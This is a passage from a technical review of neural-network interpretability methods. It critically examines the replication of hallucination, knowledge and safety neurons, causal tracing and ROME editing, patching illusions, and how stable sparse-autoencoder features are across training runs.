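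| MedGemma, BioASQ | 48.6 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

On TriviaQA, suppressing the H-Neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points. Suppressing the random neurons lowered it by 1.4 points, so more than half of the drop did not depend on how the neurons were selected. The one-point difference amounts to five questions in 500. On BioASQ, suppressing the H-Neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while suppressing the random neurons raised it by 1.8 points, a change twice as large.

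Cavus and colleagues report p-values (below 0.001 for TriviaQA and 0.026 for BioASQ) for the comparison between suppression and the unchanged model, not between H-Neurons and random neurons. The p-values come from McNemar's test, which compares the number of answers that change from right to wrong with the number that change from wrong to right. Cavus and colleagues also give no measure of how much the random result varied between draws, so readers cannot tell whether a one-point difference is unusual.

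The p-values may be too small. A drop of 0.9 points on 500 questions is only four or five answers, which could hardly produce a p-value of 0.026, so the test presumably pooled the five seeds. On TriviaQA, accuracy varied by only 0.3 or 0.4 points across seeds, whereas it would typically vary by about two points across fresh sets of 500 questions. The five seeds therefore seem to share the same questions, so pooling them would count much the same evidence five times.

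The direction of the effect is also hard to reconcile with the idea that these neurons promote hallucination, since suppressing them should not then obviously make the model less accurate. Suppression could lower accuracy if the model began declining questions it would otherwise have answered correctly, because the scoring counts refusals as wrong. But doubling the activations also lowered accuracy, as would be expected if any disturbance did some harm. Gao and colleagues had tuned λ partly to preserve TriviaQA performance under suppression, whereas the replication used a fixed setting. That setting selected nine neurons on TriviaQA, while the original proportion for this model implies about 35.

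The replication did not repeat the four compliance tests, so the original causal claim remains untested. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check for general damage to the model's abilities. They also left for future work a stronger control that intervenes on neurons highly correlated with the H-Neurons. If suppressing those correlated neurons had the same effect, the effect would not be specific to the H-Neurons. Random neurons can't test this because few of them would be plausible substitutes.

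### Overlap across datasets

In the fifth diagnostic, the TriviaQA and BioASQ sets shared four neurons, the TriviaQA and NQ-Open sets shared one, and the BioASQ and NQ-Open sets shared none. Four is far more than chance would produce, since random sets of ten and eight neurons from 348,160 would share about 0.0002 neurons on average (10 × 8 / 348,160). But chance is an easy standard to beat, and no neuron appeared in all three sets.

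Gemma's TriviaQA set also shared three neurons with MedGemma's BioASQ set. One of them, neuron 4146 in layer 16, was also among the four shared by Gemma's TriviaQA and BioASQ sets. Cavus and colleagues propose a separate ablation of this neuron but did not run it.

A probe can work on a new dataset even when repeating the selection on that dataset would pick different neurons. The average AUROC was 0.73 across all six transfers between datasets, compared with 0.83 when training and test questions came from the same dataset. But the cut-off between "hallucinated" and "correct" often failed to transfer. The BioASQ probe ranked answers from the other two datasets somewhat better than chance, but its balanced accuracy on them was 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

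Detection weakens further when the domains differ more. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested five models on six domains, including law, finance, moral reasoning and code vulnerabilities. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different populations of neurons. Unstable selection could also produce different lists of neurons, but it would not by itself explain why the probes performed worse across domains.

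### Skill neurons and safety neurons

Cavus and colleagues point to two earlier studies that, unlike the H-Neurons paper, compared neurons directly across tasks. Both studies scored each neuron separately, so two nearly identical neurons would both rank highly.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, looked for neurons that predict the right answer to a classification task. They first trained a soft prompt, a few adjustable vectors placed before the input, and left the model's own weights unchanged. A neuron "predicts" the positive label when its activation on the prompt is above its training average. If Acc is the share of correct predictions, the neuron's score is

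predictivity = max(Acc, 1 − Acc)

so a neuron that is reliably wrong counts as much as one that is reliably right. Wang and colleagues took each neuron's best position in the prompt and averaged the score over five training runs. On one sentiment task, the best neuron was right 91.6 per cent of the time, almost the same as the whole model with its prompt (91.8). Adding noise to the top neurons also reduced accuracy much more than adding it to random ones.

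Their overlap check was less direct than the replication suggests. They compared rankings of all neurons over seven tasks, not nine, and found higher rank correlations between similar tasks. Thousands of mid-ranked neurons can dominate such a correlation, so it doesn't establish that the same few neurons rank highest across tasks. A second check tested the top neurons more directly. Perturbing the neurons selected for one sentiment task hurt performance on another sentiment task more than perturbing those selected for unrelated tasks did.

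Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, compared a model before and after safety training. A neuron's change score is the root mean square difference between its activations in the two versions on the same text:

change score = √( mean of (a_before − a_after)² )

Chen and colleagues took the 20,000 neurons with the highest scores, between 2.9 and 5.7 per cent of each model. Copying these neurons' activations from the safety-trained model into the earlier one, token by token, recovered over 90 per cent of the improvement in safety. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons, matched by layer, had no effect. The H-Neurons replication lacks this direct comparison between chosen and random neurons. However, random neurons were a fairly weak control here, because those that barely changed during training would have almost the same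 activation after copying as before.

Across five training seeds, the sets of safety neurons overlapped by more than 95 per cent. This figure measures something different from the H-Neurons figure, so it does not show that the safety neurons are far more stable. Every run started from the same pre-trained model, and the training method only rescaled activations, so each neuron kept its identity across runs. Small changes in ranking that would alter a list of nine neurons can also leave a set of 20,000 almost unchanged.

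The safety neurons were stable but not specific to safety. The same method also selected about 15,000 of them for helpfulness. When Chen and colleagues copied these shared neurons' activations from a model trained to be helpful into one trained to be safe, the second model became more helpful and less safe.

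## Testing a located unit by changing it

The hallucination-neuron studies rescaled activations, and the safety-neuron study copied them from one version of a model into another. Researchers can also change a unit in several other ways, and two of these can lead to opposite conclusions about the same neurons.

### What replaces the normal value

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) defines the first four interventions in the table. Weight editing changes the model permanently rather than for a single run.

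| Intervention | What it puts in place | Question it answers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | Does the model need this unit's output at all? | Zero may be far from any normal value, so the disturbance itself does damage |
| Mean ablation | The unit's average over a set of prompts | Does it matter that the value varies between prompts? | The average may be a value that no real prompt produces |
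| Resampling | The unit's value on another prompt | Does the answer depend on what is particular to this prompt? | It misses whatever the two prompts have in common |
| Activation patching | The unit's value on a chosen source prompt | Can this unit move the answer towards the source's answer? | It may only disrupt the old answer |
| Weight editing | New weights | Can a change here alter what the model does from now on? | It may override information held elsewhere |

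Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, ten two-option questions about capital cities. Yavuz measured the margin, the model's raw score for the right option minus its score for the wrong one. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons, mainly by how much setting them to zero reduced the margin.

Zeroing all 12 lowered the margin by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. Zeroing a group selected on these questions also lowered the margin on ten new ones, by 24 per cent. By the standards of most studies in earlier sections, this would count as a successful localisation. But when Yavuz replaced the same neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, the margin changed by at most about 1 per cent.

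The activations explain why zeroing and resampling gave different results. A typical neuron in the group had a value of about 2.5 and differed by only about 0.12 from its average on the other questions. Zeroing therefore removed a large, nearly constant signal that the model relied on, while resampling changed the activations very little. The model needs these neurons to answer, but there is no sign that they carry information specific to Paris. A random-neuron control cannot reveal this, because random neurons don't supply the constant signal.

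The resampling result also depends on where the new values come from. If the neurons respond to the question format, values taken from a recipe might have done more damage than values from another capital question. A second team needs to know the source of the values, so a report that says only "resampled" is incomplete.

### When the rest of the network compensates

Ablation can also underestimate a unit's contribution because of self-repair, in which other components, such as backup attention heads, make up for the loss. If a head adds 3 to the margin and its backup adds 2 when that head is missing, ablating the head lowers the margin by only 1. In 2023 Tom McGrath and colleagues described a broader form, the Hydra effect, in which later layers compensate for an ablated one. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) cite that work in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* as evidence that patching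 whole components can miss ones that matter.

Researchers can check for self-repair by holding the later components at their original values while they ablate the unit. In the example, the margin then falls by 3, which is what the head contributes in normal operation. The earlier drop of 1 is what the model loses without the head. Both figures are correct, and which one a researcher needs depends on whether the goal is to explain a behaviour (3) or disable it (1).

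### Knowledge neurons

One claim has been through nearly all of these interventions, which makes it a good case for seeing what survives. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, proposed that a few neurons in BERT's feed-forward blocks express a given fact, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. They scored each neuron with integrated gradients:

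Attr(w) = w̄ ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal activation, and P(αw̄) is the probability of the right answer when the activation is αw̄. As α goes from 0 to 1, the activation rises from zero to its normal value, and the integral adds up the resulting changes in probability. They approximated the integral with 20 steps, then filtered the neurons in four stages.

1. Write several different prompts for the fact. The dataset had 27,738 facts, with an average of 8.63 prompt templates per relation (such as "capital of").

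2. Score every feed-forward neuron on each prompt.

3. For each prompt, keep the neurons that score more than 0.2 times the highest score.

4. Keep only the neurons that pass on a large enough share of the prompts. The share starts at 70 per cent, and moves up or down in steps of five points until the facts in a relation have between two and five neurons on average.

The last stage removes neurons that respond to the wording of one prompt. It also fixes the size of the result in advance. Dai and colleagues found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, but the procedure would have returned only a few for any kind of fact, even one stored across many neurons.

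Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 29 per cent, and doubling them raised it by 31 per cent. Zeroing or doubling neurons chosen for high activation had almost no effect. The drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because the integral in the selection formula equals P(w̄) − P(0), the probability lost by zeroing that one neuron. Zeroing neurons selected by this score therefore largely repeats the selection, and Dai and colleagues mention no separate prompts for the test. The rise from doubling is better evidence, because doubling takes the neurons outside the range used to select them.

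They also tested detection on text from the web. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on passages that mentioned both Ireland and Dublin (or the equivalent pair), with the answer hidden, and 0.019 on passages that mentioned only the first. Finally, they edited the weights through which the neurons affect the output to replace one answer with another. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4 per cent of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons.

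### Causal tracing and ROME

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts in whole layers instead of single neurons. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. A clean run, in which the model predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all the activations.

2. A corrupted run, in which they add random noise to the representation of "Space Needle", so that the model usually gets the answer wrong.

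3. A restored run, with the same noise, in which they put back the clean activations at one layer and one token.

The indirect effect of that place is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activations at layer 15 on the last token of the subject ("Needle") recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the feed-forward blocks had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

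Restoring a state, unlike ablating it, tests whether the state carries enough information to help the model recover the answer, though another state might do so too. To find out whether the feed-forward blocks recalled the answer, Meng and colleagues held them at their corrupted values while restoring earlier states. Restoring states in the lowest layers then had no effect, so their effect had depended on later feed-forward blocks.

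They next tried to write new facts into the place they had found. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) treats a weight matrix W in one feed-forward block as a memory that returns a value v when given a key k. The key k* is the block's internal activation on the subject's last token. An optimisation finds the value v* that would make the model give the new answer, say "Paris". The edited matrix is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

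Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives Wk* + (v* − Wk*), which equals v*. The matrix C describes how keys vary in ordinary text, and including it minimises the disturbance to other memories.

In a test on 7,500 false facts, ROME made the false answer more probable than the true one every time, and in 96.4 per cent of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more probable in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. After editing knowledge neurons on the same test, the false answer was more probable in only 28.7 per cent of cases, compared with 22.2 per cent without any edit. The 2021 editing result came from BERT and largely failed to carry over to GPT-2 XL.

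Edits also worked best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, roughly where tracing had found the strongest effects. Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that they had located the facts.

### Does tracing predict the best layer to edit?

That agreement was between averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked it fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already recalled correctly. Tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and a related method usually edit. If location mattered, editing a fact at a given layer should have worked better when tracing found that fact there.

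A larger tracing effect did not predict a more successful edit. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. In regressions that Hase and colleagues fitted to predict success, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

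Those figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation left to explain. But the result also held for other measures of success and other editing methods. Hase and colleagues also tried four other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Across all the combinations, layer explained an average of 58.5 per cent of the variation and tracing added at most 3.2 points. Tracing added most when the edit copied the tracing set-up, by training the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject.

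Hase and colleagues argue that tracing identifies where the model's activations carry a fact during a run, whereas editing tests where a change can alter the output, so they do not conclude that tracing is wrong. Information builds up over many layers, and an edit in one layer may override what others contribute. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact. Tracing also helped in choosing which token to edit, since edits at the last subject token work better on average.

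This defence preserves the case for causal tracing but weakens the argument linking it to ROME. If edits succeed just as well where a fact is not stored, a successful edit is not evidence that the fact was stored at the edited location. The same applies to Dai and colleagues' edits to knowledge neurons.

### Do the neurons store knowledge?

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied the knowledge-neuron procedure to grammar rather than facts about the world. They used pairs such as "those horses" and "that horses" to search BERT for neurons behind determiner-noun agreement. One neuron turned up in every pair with "these" or "those". Another turned up in 93 per cent of pairs with "this" and 75 per cent of pairs with "that".

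The search returns a few neurons whatever the subject, so Niu and colleagues also compared the cut-offs, or the share of prompts a neuron had to pass to be kept. For the grammar tests, cut-offs of 62 to 78 per cent left two to five neurons. For a selection of factual relations, the cut-offs ranged from 52 to 81 per cent. By this measure, grammar is about as localised as facts are, and its neurons are in the same upper layers.

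Suppressing the plural neuron made plural words such as "these" and "several" less likely, including words that had not been used in the search. It also affected "scattered", which can go with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more often precedes a plural. Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Suppressing it changed few answers. On the task with the largest effect, the share of correct choices fell from 100 to 94.8 per cent. The 29 per cent drop in probability that Dai and colleagues reported can also leave the model's answer unchanged, since it would lower a probability of 0.60 to 0.43, which may still be the highest.

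ROME changes answers much more reliably, at least 96 per cent of the time in these tests, but the changes don't spread to statements that mean the same thing. After GPT-2 XL was edited to say that the capital of Canada is Rome, it still wrote that Ottawa was the capital when the sentence began with "Ottawa". A model edited to recommend a lawyer for a toothache still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward blocks store patterns of "token expression" that do not amount to knowledge.

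Meng and colleagues had already said that ROME's edits work in one direction, so changing a fact and its converse takes two edits. Whether a one-directional association counts as "knowledge" is partly a question of definition. The synonym failures are harder to dismiss, because someone who believed that lawyers treat toothache would also believe that they treat "tooth pain". The evidence still supports the narrower claim that changing these weights changes the model's output after particular phrases.

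### Does a rephrased fact select the same neurons?

Dai and colleagues kept only the neurons that many prompts had in common, which hides how much the prompts disagreed. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, measured the disagreement. They selected neurons separately for each rephrasing of a fact and calculated

consistency = neurons selected for at least two rephrasings / neurons selected for any rephrasing

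This is more lenient than Jaccard similarity over all the sets, which would count only neurons that every rephrasing selects. Even so, under a fixed cut-off, three selection methods all classified 42 per cent of facts as inconsistent in GPT-2, 55 per cent in LLaMA2-7b and 77 per cent in LLaMA3-8b. The cut-off is a choice, but the scores were low on both sides of it. With the original selection method in LLaMA3-8b, the "consistent" facts had an average score of only 0.16 and the inconsistent ones 0.03. (Chen and colleagues also report a highly significant difference between the two groups, which was inevitable after they had used the score to divide them.)

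An erasure experiment makes it less likely that the model always used the same neurons and a noisy selection method produced the pattern. Chen and colleagues erased the weights linked to the neurons selected for one phrasing, then scored the effect on that phrasing and on the others. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, the scores were 0.34 and 0.04, so the neurons mattered mainly for the phrasing used to select them. For consistent facts, the scores were 0.28 and 0.30.

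Erasing the neurons for all the phrasings together raised the score on other phrasings to 0.40. It also damaged the model, whose perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text) rose by 105 per cent. Chen and colleagues propose that neurons are specific to queries rather than facts, and that attention selects which neurons each query uses. The effect of changing the neurons held up for the original prompt, but the claim that these neurons store the fact did not.

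### How many of the neurons are necessary?

In a second experiment, Yavuz tested whether other neurons could have had the same effect. The experiment followed a 2026 essay by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which removing 18 neurons from the model Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons did not.

Yavuz built similar questions for three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters rather than testing those 18 neurons. One asks who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. To answer "Scar", the model has to work out that the main character is Simba. Yavuz selected 12 neurons for each question and patched in their activations from the simpler question of who the main character is. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then ranked the intermediate answer ("Simba") above the right one. Patching 12 random neurons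 never had this effect.

Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. The smallest subset that changed the preference had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question and model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preference.

Whether separate subsets of neurons could each reverse the preference depended heavily on how confident the model had been. If each of the 12 neurons lowered the margin by 1, any four would reverse a preference with a margin of 3, and the 12 would contain three separate groups of four. With a margin of 10, it would take 11 neurons, and any two such groups would overlap. The real effects were close to additive, and the results fit this pattern. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after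 seeing some of the data. Whether certain neurons appear indispensable may therefore depend as much on the prompt as on the neurons.

A good part of the effect came from disrupting the right answer rather than from carrying over "Simba". Patching the same neurons with activations from an unrelated two-step question typically lowered the margin by 85 to 92 per cent of its original value. The neurons were still specific to their question in one respect. When Yavuz patched them on a different question, using activations from that question's own first step, the margin typically fell by only 9 to 18 per cent.

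With the neurons held fixed, the subsets that worked best on one phrasing also worked best on others, with rank correlations of about 0.98. This seems to conflict with the erasure results of Chen and colleagues, but Yavuz changed activations only at the last token of the prompt and left out rephrasings that the model couldn't answer fairly confidently. Fixed neurons may also keep working on a new phrasing even if a fresh selection would pick different ones, as happened with the hallucination probes on new datasets. Yavuz's study is small, with at most 11 questions per model and one random group for each, and it looked for alternatives only among the 12 neurons already selected.

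### The subspace illusion

Researchers can patch a single direction in activation space instead of whole neurons, and some methods search for the direction whose patch best produces the desired answer. Makelov and colleagues showed that such a search can succeed with a direction the model does not use. If v is a direction of length 1, patching from prompt A into prompt B changes B's activation to

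patched B = B + (p_A − p_B)v

where p_A and p_B measure how far the two activations extend along v.

Suppose a layer has two dimensions. The first differs between the prompts, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second can change the answer but is normally zero. The activation is (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B. Patching B along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2 replaces its projection onto v, p_B = −1/√2, with A's, p_A = 1/√2. This adds √2 · v = (1, 1) to B's activation, giving (0, 1). The second dimension is now active, so the answer changes.

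The diagonal correlates with the prompts through a dimension that has no effect on the answer, and it changes the answer through a dimension that was dormant. Patching the whole layer reveals this, because it turns (−1, 0) into (1, 0) without changing the answer. A direction is suspect if patching it has a much larger effect than patching the whole layer that contains it.

Makelov and colleagues found a case of this in a language model identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something. A direction in one feed-forward layer seemed to encode the position of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed very little to the task. They don't reject the method as a whole, because they also found a direction for the same information that passed further tests of its role. They showed that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one weight edit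 like ROME's. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that did not store the fact, which would explain what Hase and colleagues observed.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, since even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but say the examples have moved the field forward.

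The disagreement is partly about what it means for a model to use a direction. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the same mathematics also describes two directions that both carry the information and normally cancel out, in which case the patch has revealed something real. They think this reading is implausible because their results suggest that nearly every feed-forward layer between two communicating components would contain such a pair. On either reading, the patch alone doesn't show that the model normally relies on the direction.

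### Planting information in known weights

These disputes are hard to settle because nobody knows where the model keeps a fact. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, avoided this problem by putting new information into a small, known set of weights and checking whether localisation methods could find it. In a second test, they switched off the neurons each method picked for a passage the model memorised in training, and measured how much of the passage it forgot. The five methods tested ranked consistently across the two tests, and all showed some ability to localise. But even the successful methods picked neurons that were not specific to a single passage.

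A planted fact has a correct location because the researchers put it in one place. Ordinary training may spread a fact over many layers, so a method that reliably finds planted facts could still return an arbitrary part of a fact the model learned that way.

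## Whether the same features reappear when training is repeated

Patching and editing act on units that researchers have already chosen. When those units are features from a sparse autoencoder, training the autoencoder again might produce different features. To test this, researchers first need a rule for deciding when a feature from one run counts as the same as a feature from another.

### Matching two dictionaries

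Features can't be matched between training runs by their index numbers, and neither can neurons. Paulo and Belrose (2025) explain why in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. If someone shuffles the rows of a trained encoder matrix and rearranges the columns of the decoder matrix to match, the autoencoder still gives the same output for every input and contains the same features, but feature 212 is now probably a different one. Training from a new seed reassigns the numbers in much the same way.

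Feature numbers can carry over between two runs that start from the same initial weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. An earlier study had used that collection to match features between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think its positive results probably depended on the shared seed.

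Researchers usually compare the features' directions instead, using cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Two common rules turn these similarities into matches. The best-match rule pairs each feature with the most similar feature in the other dictionary, even if another feature has the same partner. One-to-one matching gives every feature its own partner, using the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total similarity.

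Best-match and one-to-one matching can give different results. Suppose features A and B in the first dictionary have cosine similarities of 0.95 and 0.80 with feature X in the second, and 0.3 and 0.2 with feature Y. The best-match rule pairs both with X, so both seem to have reappeared. One-to-one matching maximises the total similarity, so it pairs A with X and B with Y, for a total of 1.15, rather than A with Y and B with X, for 1.10. B's similarity to its partner is then only 0.2, so B counts as missing.

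Two features usually count as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees or less. This threshold is far above chance. In a layer with 768 dimensions, such as GPT-2's, the best match for a random direction among 16,384 other random directions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.14. But 0.7 squared is 0.49, so about half of one feature's squared length may lie outside the other's direction. Features that match at the threshold are therefore closely related but not identical.

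### Two seeds, then nine

Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on a feed-forward block of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the random seed. They matched features one-to-one between the autoencoders, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this test, the two autoencoders shared 42 per cent of their features. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, the figure was 30 per cent.

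The choice of matching rule made little difference. The similarities also fell into two groups, one high and one low, so the result does not depend on a threshold that splits a single cluster.

With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of the features in a run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same independent 42 per cent chance of reappearing in each new run, only about 1 per cent would be missing from all eight (0.58⁸). Some features must therefore recur much more reliably than others.

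Some of the features that did not recur were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it would activate. The feature matched to it in the other run had an alignment of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. A description can therefore predict a feature's activations well on new text even if the feature does not recur when the autoencoder is retrained.

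The overlap fell as the dictionary grew and as more features could be active at once, and rose with longer training. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty on activations shared more features than TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations. These differences may explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and an L1 penalty, found that over 90 per cent of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

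Agreement can be much lower. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, trained autoencoders on small networks that solve physics equations, and only 1 to 2 per cent of features matched across autoencoder seeds with a cosine similarity above 0.7. The average match was 0.33 to 0.37, compared with about 0.27 for the best match between random directions in a space that small. They argue that the effects of removing features stay equally localised across seeds of the physics network, not the autoencoder, with a standard deviation below 0.05 for four of the six equations. But the table they cite gives spreads of 0.11 to 0.33.

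### Ninety-six runs

Two runs reveal only whether a feature recurred once. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the initial weights, and estimated each feature's probability of reappearing:

p_i = (other runs with a feature at a cosine of at least 0.7 to feature i) / 95

They used the best-match rule on decoder vectors. One-to-one matching produced almost the same set of matched features, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.978.

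The average probability was about 0.75, so two of these runs would be expected to share about 75 per cent of their features. This is directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42 and 30 per cent. Several differences could explain the higher figure, including a smaller dictionary, a different model and a matching criterion that did not also require encoder vectors to match.

The distribution behind the average has a peak at each end. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 per cent. They report 52 per cent of features as stable and 10 per cent as unstable in one table, but 45 and 8 per cent in another, for what appears to be the same setting. As they increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at around 8 per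 cent.

Unstable features were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. They also tended to respond to spelling, such as "wr" at the start of a word, whereas a typical stable feature responded to expressions of purpose such as "so as to". Among features whose descriptions scored well, 39 per cent of the unstable ones had the word "substring" in their description, compared with 11 per cent of the stable ones. GPT-5 correctly sorted 88 of 100 features into the two groups from their descriptions alone. A researcher who can do only one training run could therefore reasonably guess which features would reappear in another.

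To measure how much each group contributes, Gerasimov and colleagues ran two masking tests, in which they set the activations of randomly chosen features to zero before the decoder added the features together. One test measured the share of the variance in GPT-2's activations that the reconstruction still explained. In the other, they patched the damaged reconstruction into GPT-2 and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token.

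Masking unstable features might do less damage simply because they are active less often, so the team masked four of them for every stable feature and repeated each test with ten random draws. Masking the unstable features still had only a small effect on both measures, while masking the stable ones did considerably more damage.

The features that recur thus account for most of the autoencoder's contribution to reconstruction and prediction. But the tests averaged over randomly chosen features and ordinary text, so one unstable feature could still matter a great deal for a narrow behaviour, as the scene classifier's "bed" unit did.

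### Different features in the same space

An unstable feature may be missing from another run because nothing there represents the same information, or because the other run represents it using different directions. A small example shows how the second can happen. Suppose part of a layer has four dimensions, and one run learns the coordinate axes:

(1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1)

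Another run learns these four vectors:

(½, ½, ½, ½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, −½, ½)

All eight vectors have a length of 1, so the cosine between any two is just their dot product. Between a vector from the first run and one from the second, it is always 0.5 or −0.5. Nothing reaches 0.7, and by either matching rule the two runs have no features in common. Yet adding half of each vector in the second set gives (1, 0, 0, 0), and other combinations give the remaining axes. The two sets span exactly the same space. (An autoencoder's activations cannot be negative, so each run would also need the opposites of its four vectors, but their cosines across runs are 0.5 or −0.5 too.)

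Sparsity is supposed to determine which set of features the autoencoder learns. The input (1, 0, 0, 0) needs one active feature from the first run's set and four from the second's, so if most inputs lie along the axes, training should favour the first set. If the inputs are spread evenly in every direction, neither set has an advantage, and the random seed may determine which is learned.

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for signs of this in GPT-2. They first estimated how many dimensions each group of features occupies, using a measure called effective rank:

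effective rank = exp(−Σ q_k ln q_k)

Here q_k is the k-th singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. Each singular value measures how far the features extend along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If the features extend equally along n directions and not at all along the others, the effective rank is n. For groups of equal size, the effective rank was about 450 to 500 for unstable features and about 620 for stable ones, out of 768 dimensions.

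The directions that best summarised the unstable features in one run also summarised those in other runs well. Some of this agreement is unavoidable, because a random subspace with 60 per cent of the dimensions captures, on average, 60 per cent of any vector's squared length. Stronger evidence comes from a simple classifier trained to distinguish unstable features from all others by their direction. It worked almost as well on a different run as on the one it was trained on. Its F1 score levelled off at around 0.7. The unstable features must therefore occupy a similar region each time, even though the individual vectors change.

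They also built an artificial dataset in which this explanation was true by design. It had 100 features in 32 dimensions. Of these, 80 pointed in unrelated directions and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. Autoencoders trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly every time, but features from the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. The subspace occupied by the learned features was still much more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

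This shows that crowding features into a small subspace is enough to make them unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that crowding explains every unstable feature in GPT-2, where the subspace has hundreds of dimensions rather than two. Where crowding is the cause, a claim about the whole subspace could replicate even if a claim about any single feature in it would not.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

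The features a dictionary learns also depend on its size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 features on the same GPT-2 layer. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units are atomic, meaning that they don't divide into smaller ones.

To test for completeness, they inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. A feature that improved the reconstruction must have added something the smaller dictionary lacked. Trying every combination would have taken too long, so they classified a feature as new if its highest cosine with any feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. (For Gemma Scope, they used 0.4, and they chose both values after exploring the data.)

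When the dictionary grew from 768 to 1,536 features, 657 of the features were new. One responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterpart in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. The other 879 features all had counterparts in the smaller dictionary, so at least 111 of them must have shared a counterpart with another feature. This would happen if broad features split into several narrower ones.

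Larger dictionaries also merge features. In an example from Leask and colleagues, each object has one of three colours and one of three shapes. A dictionary with six features can describe a blue square by combining "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine can give every combination its own feature, so that only one has to be active. The sparsity objective rewards this even though "blue square" is not a basic unit.

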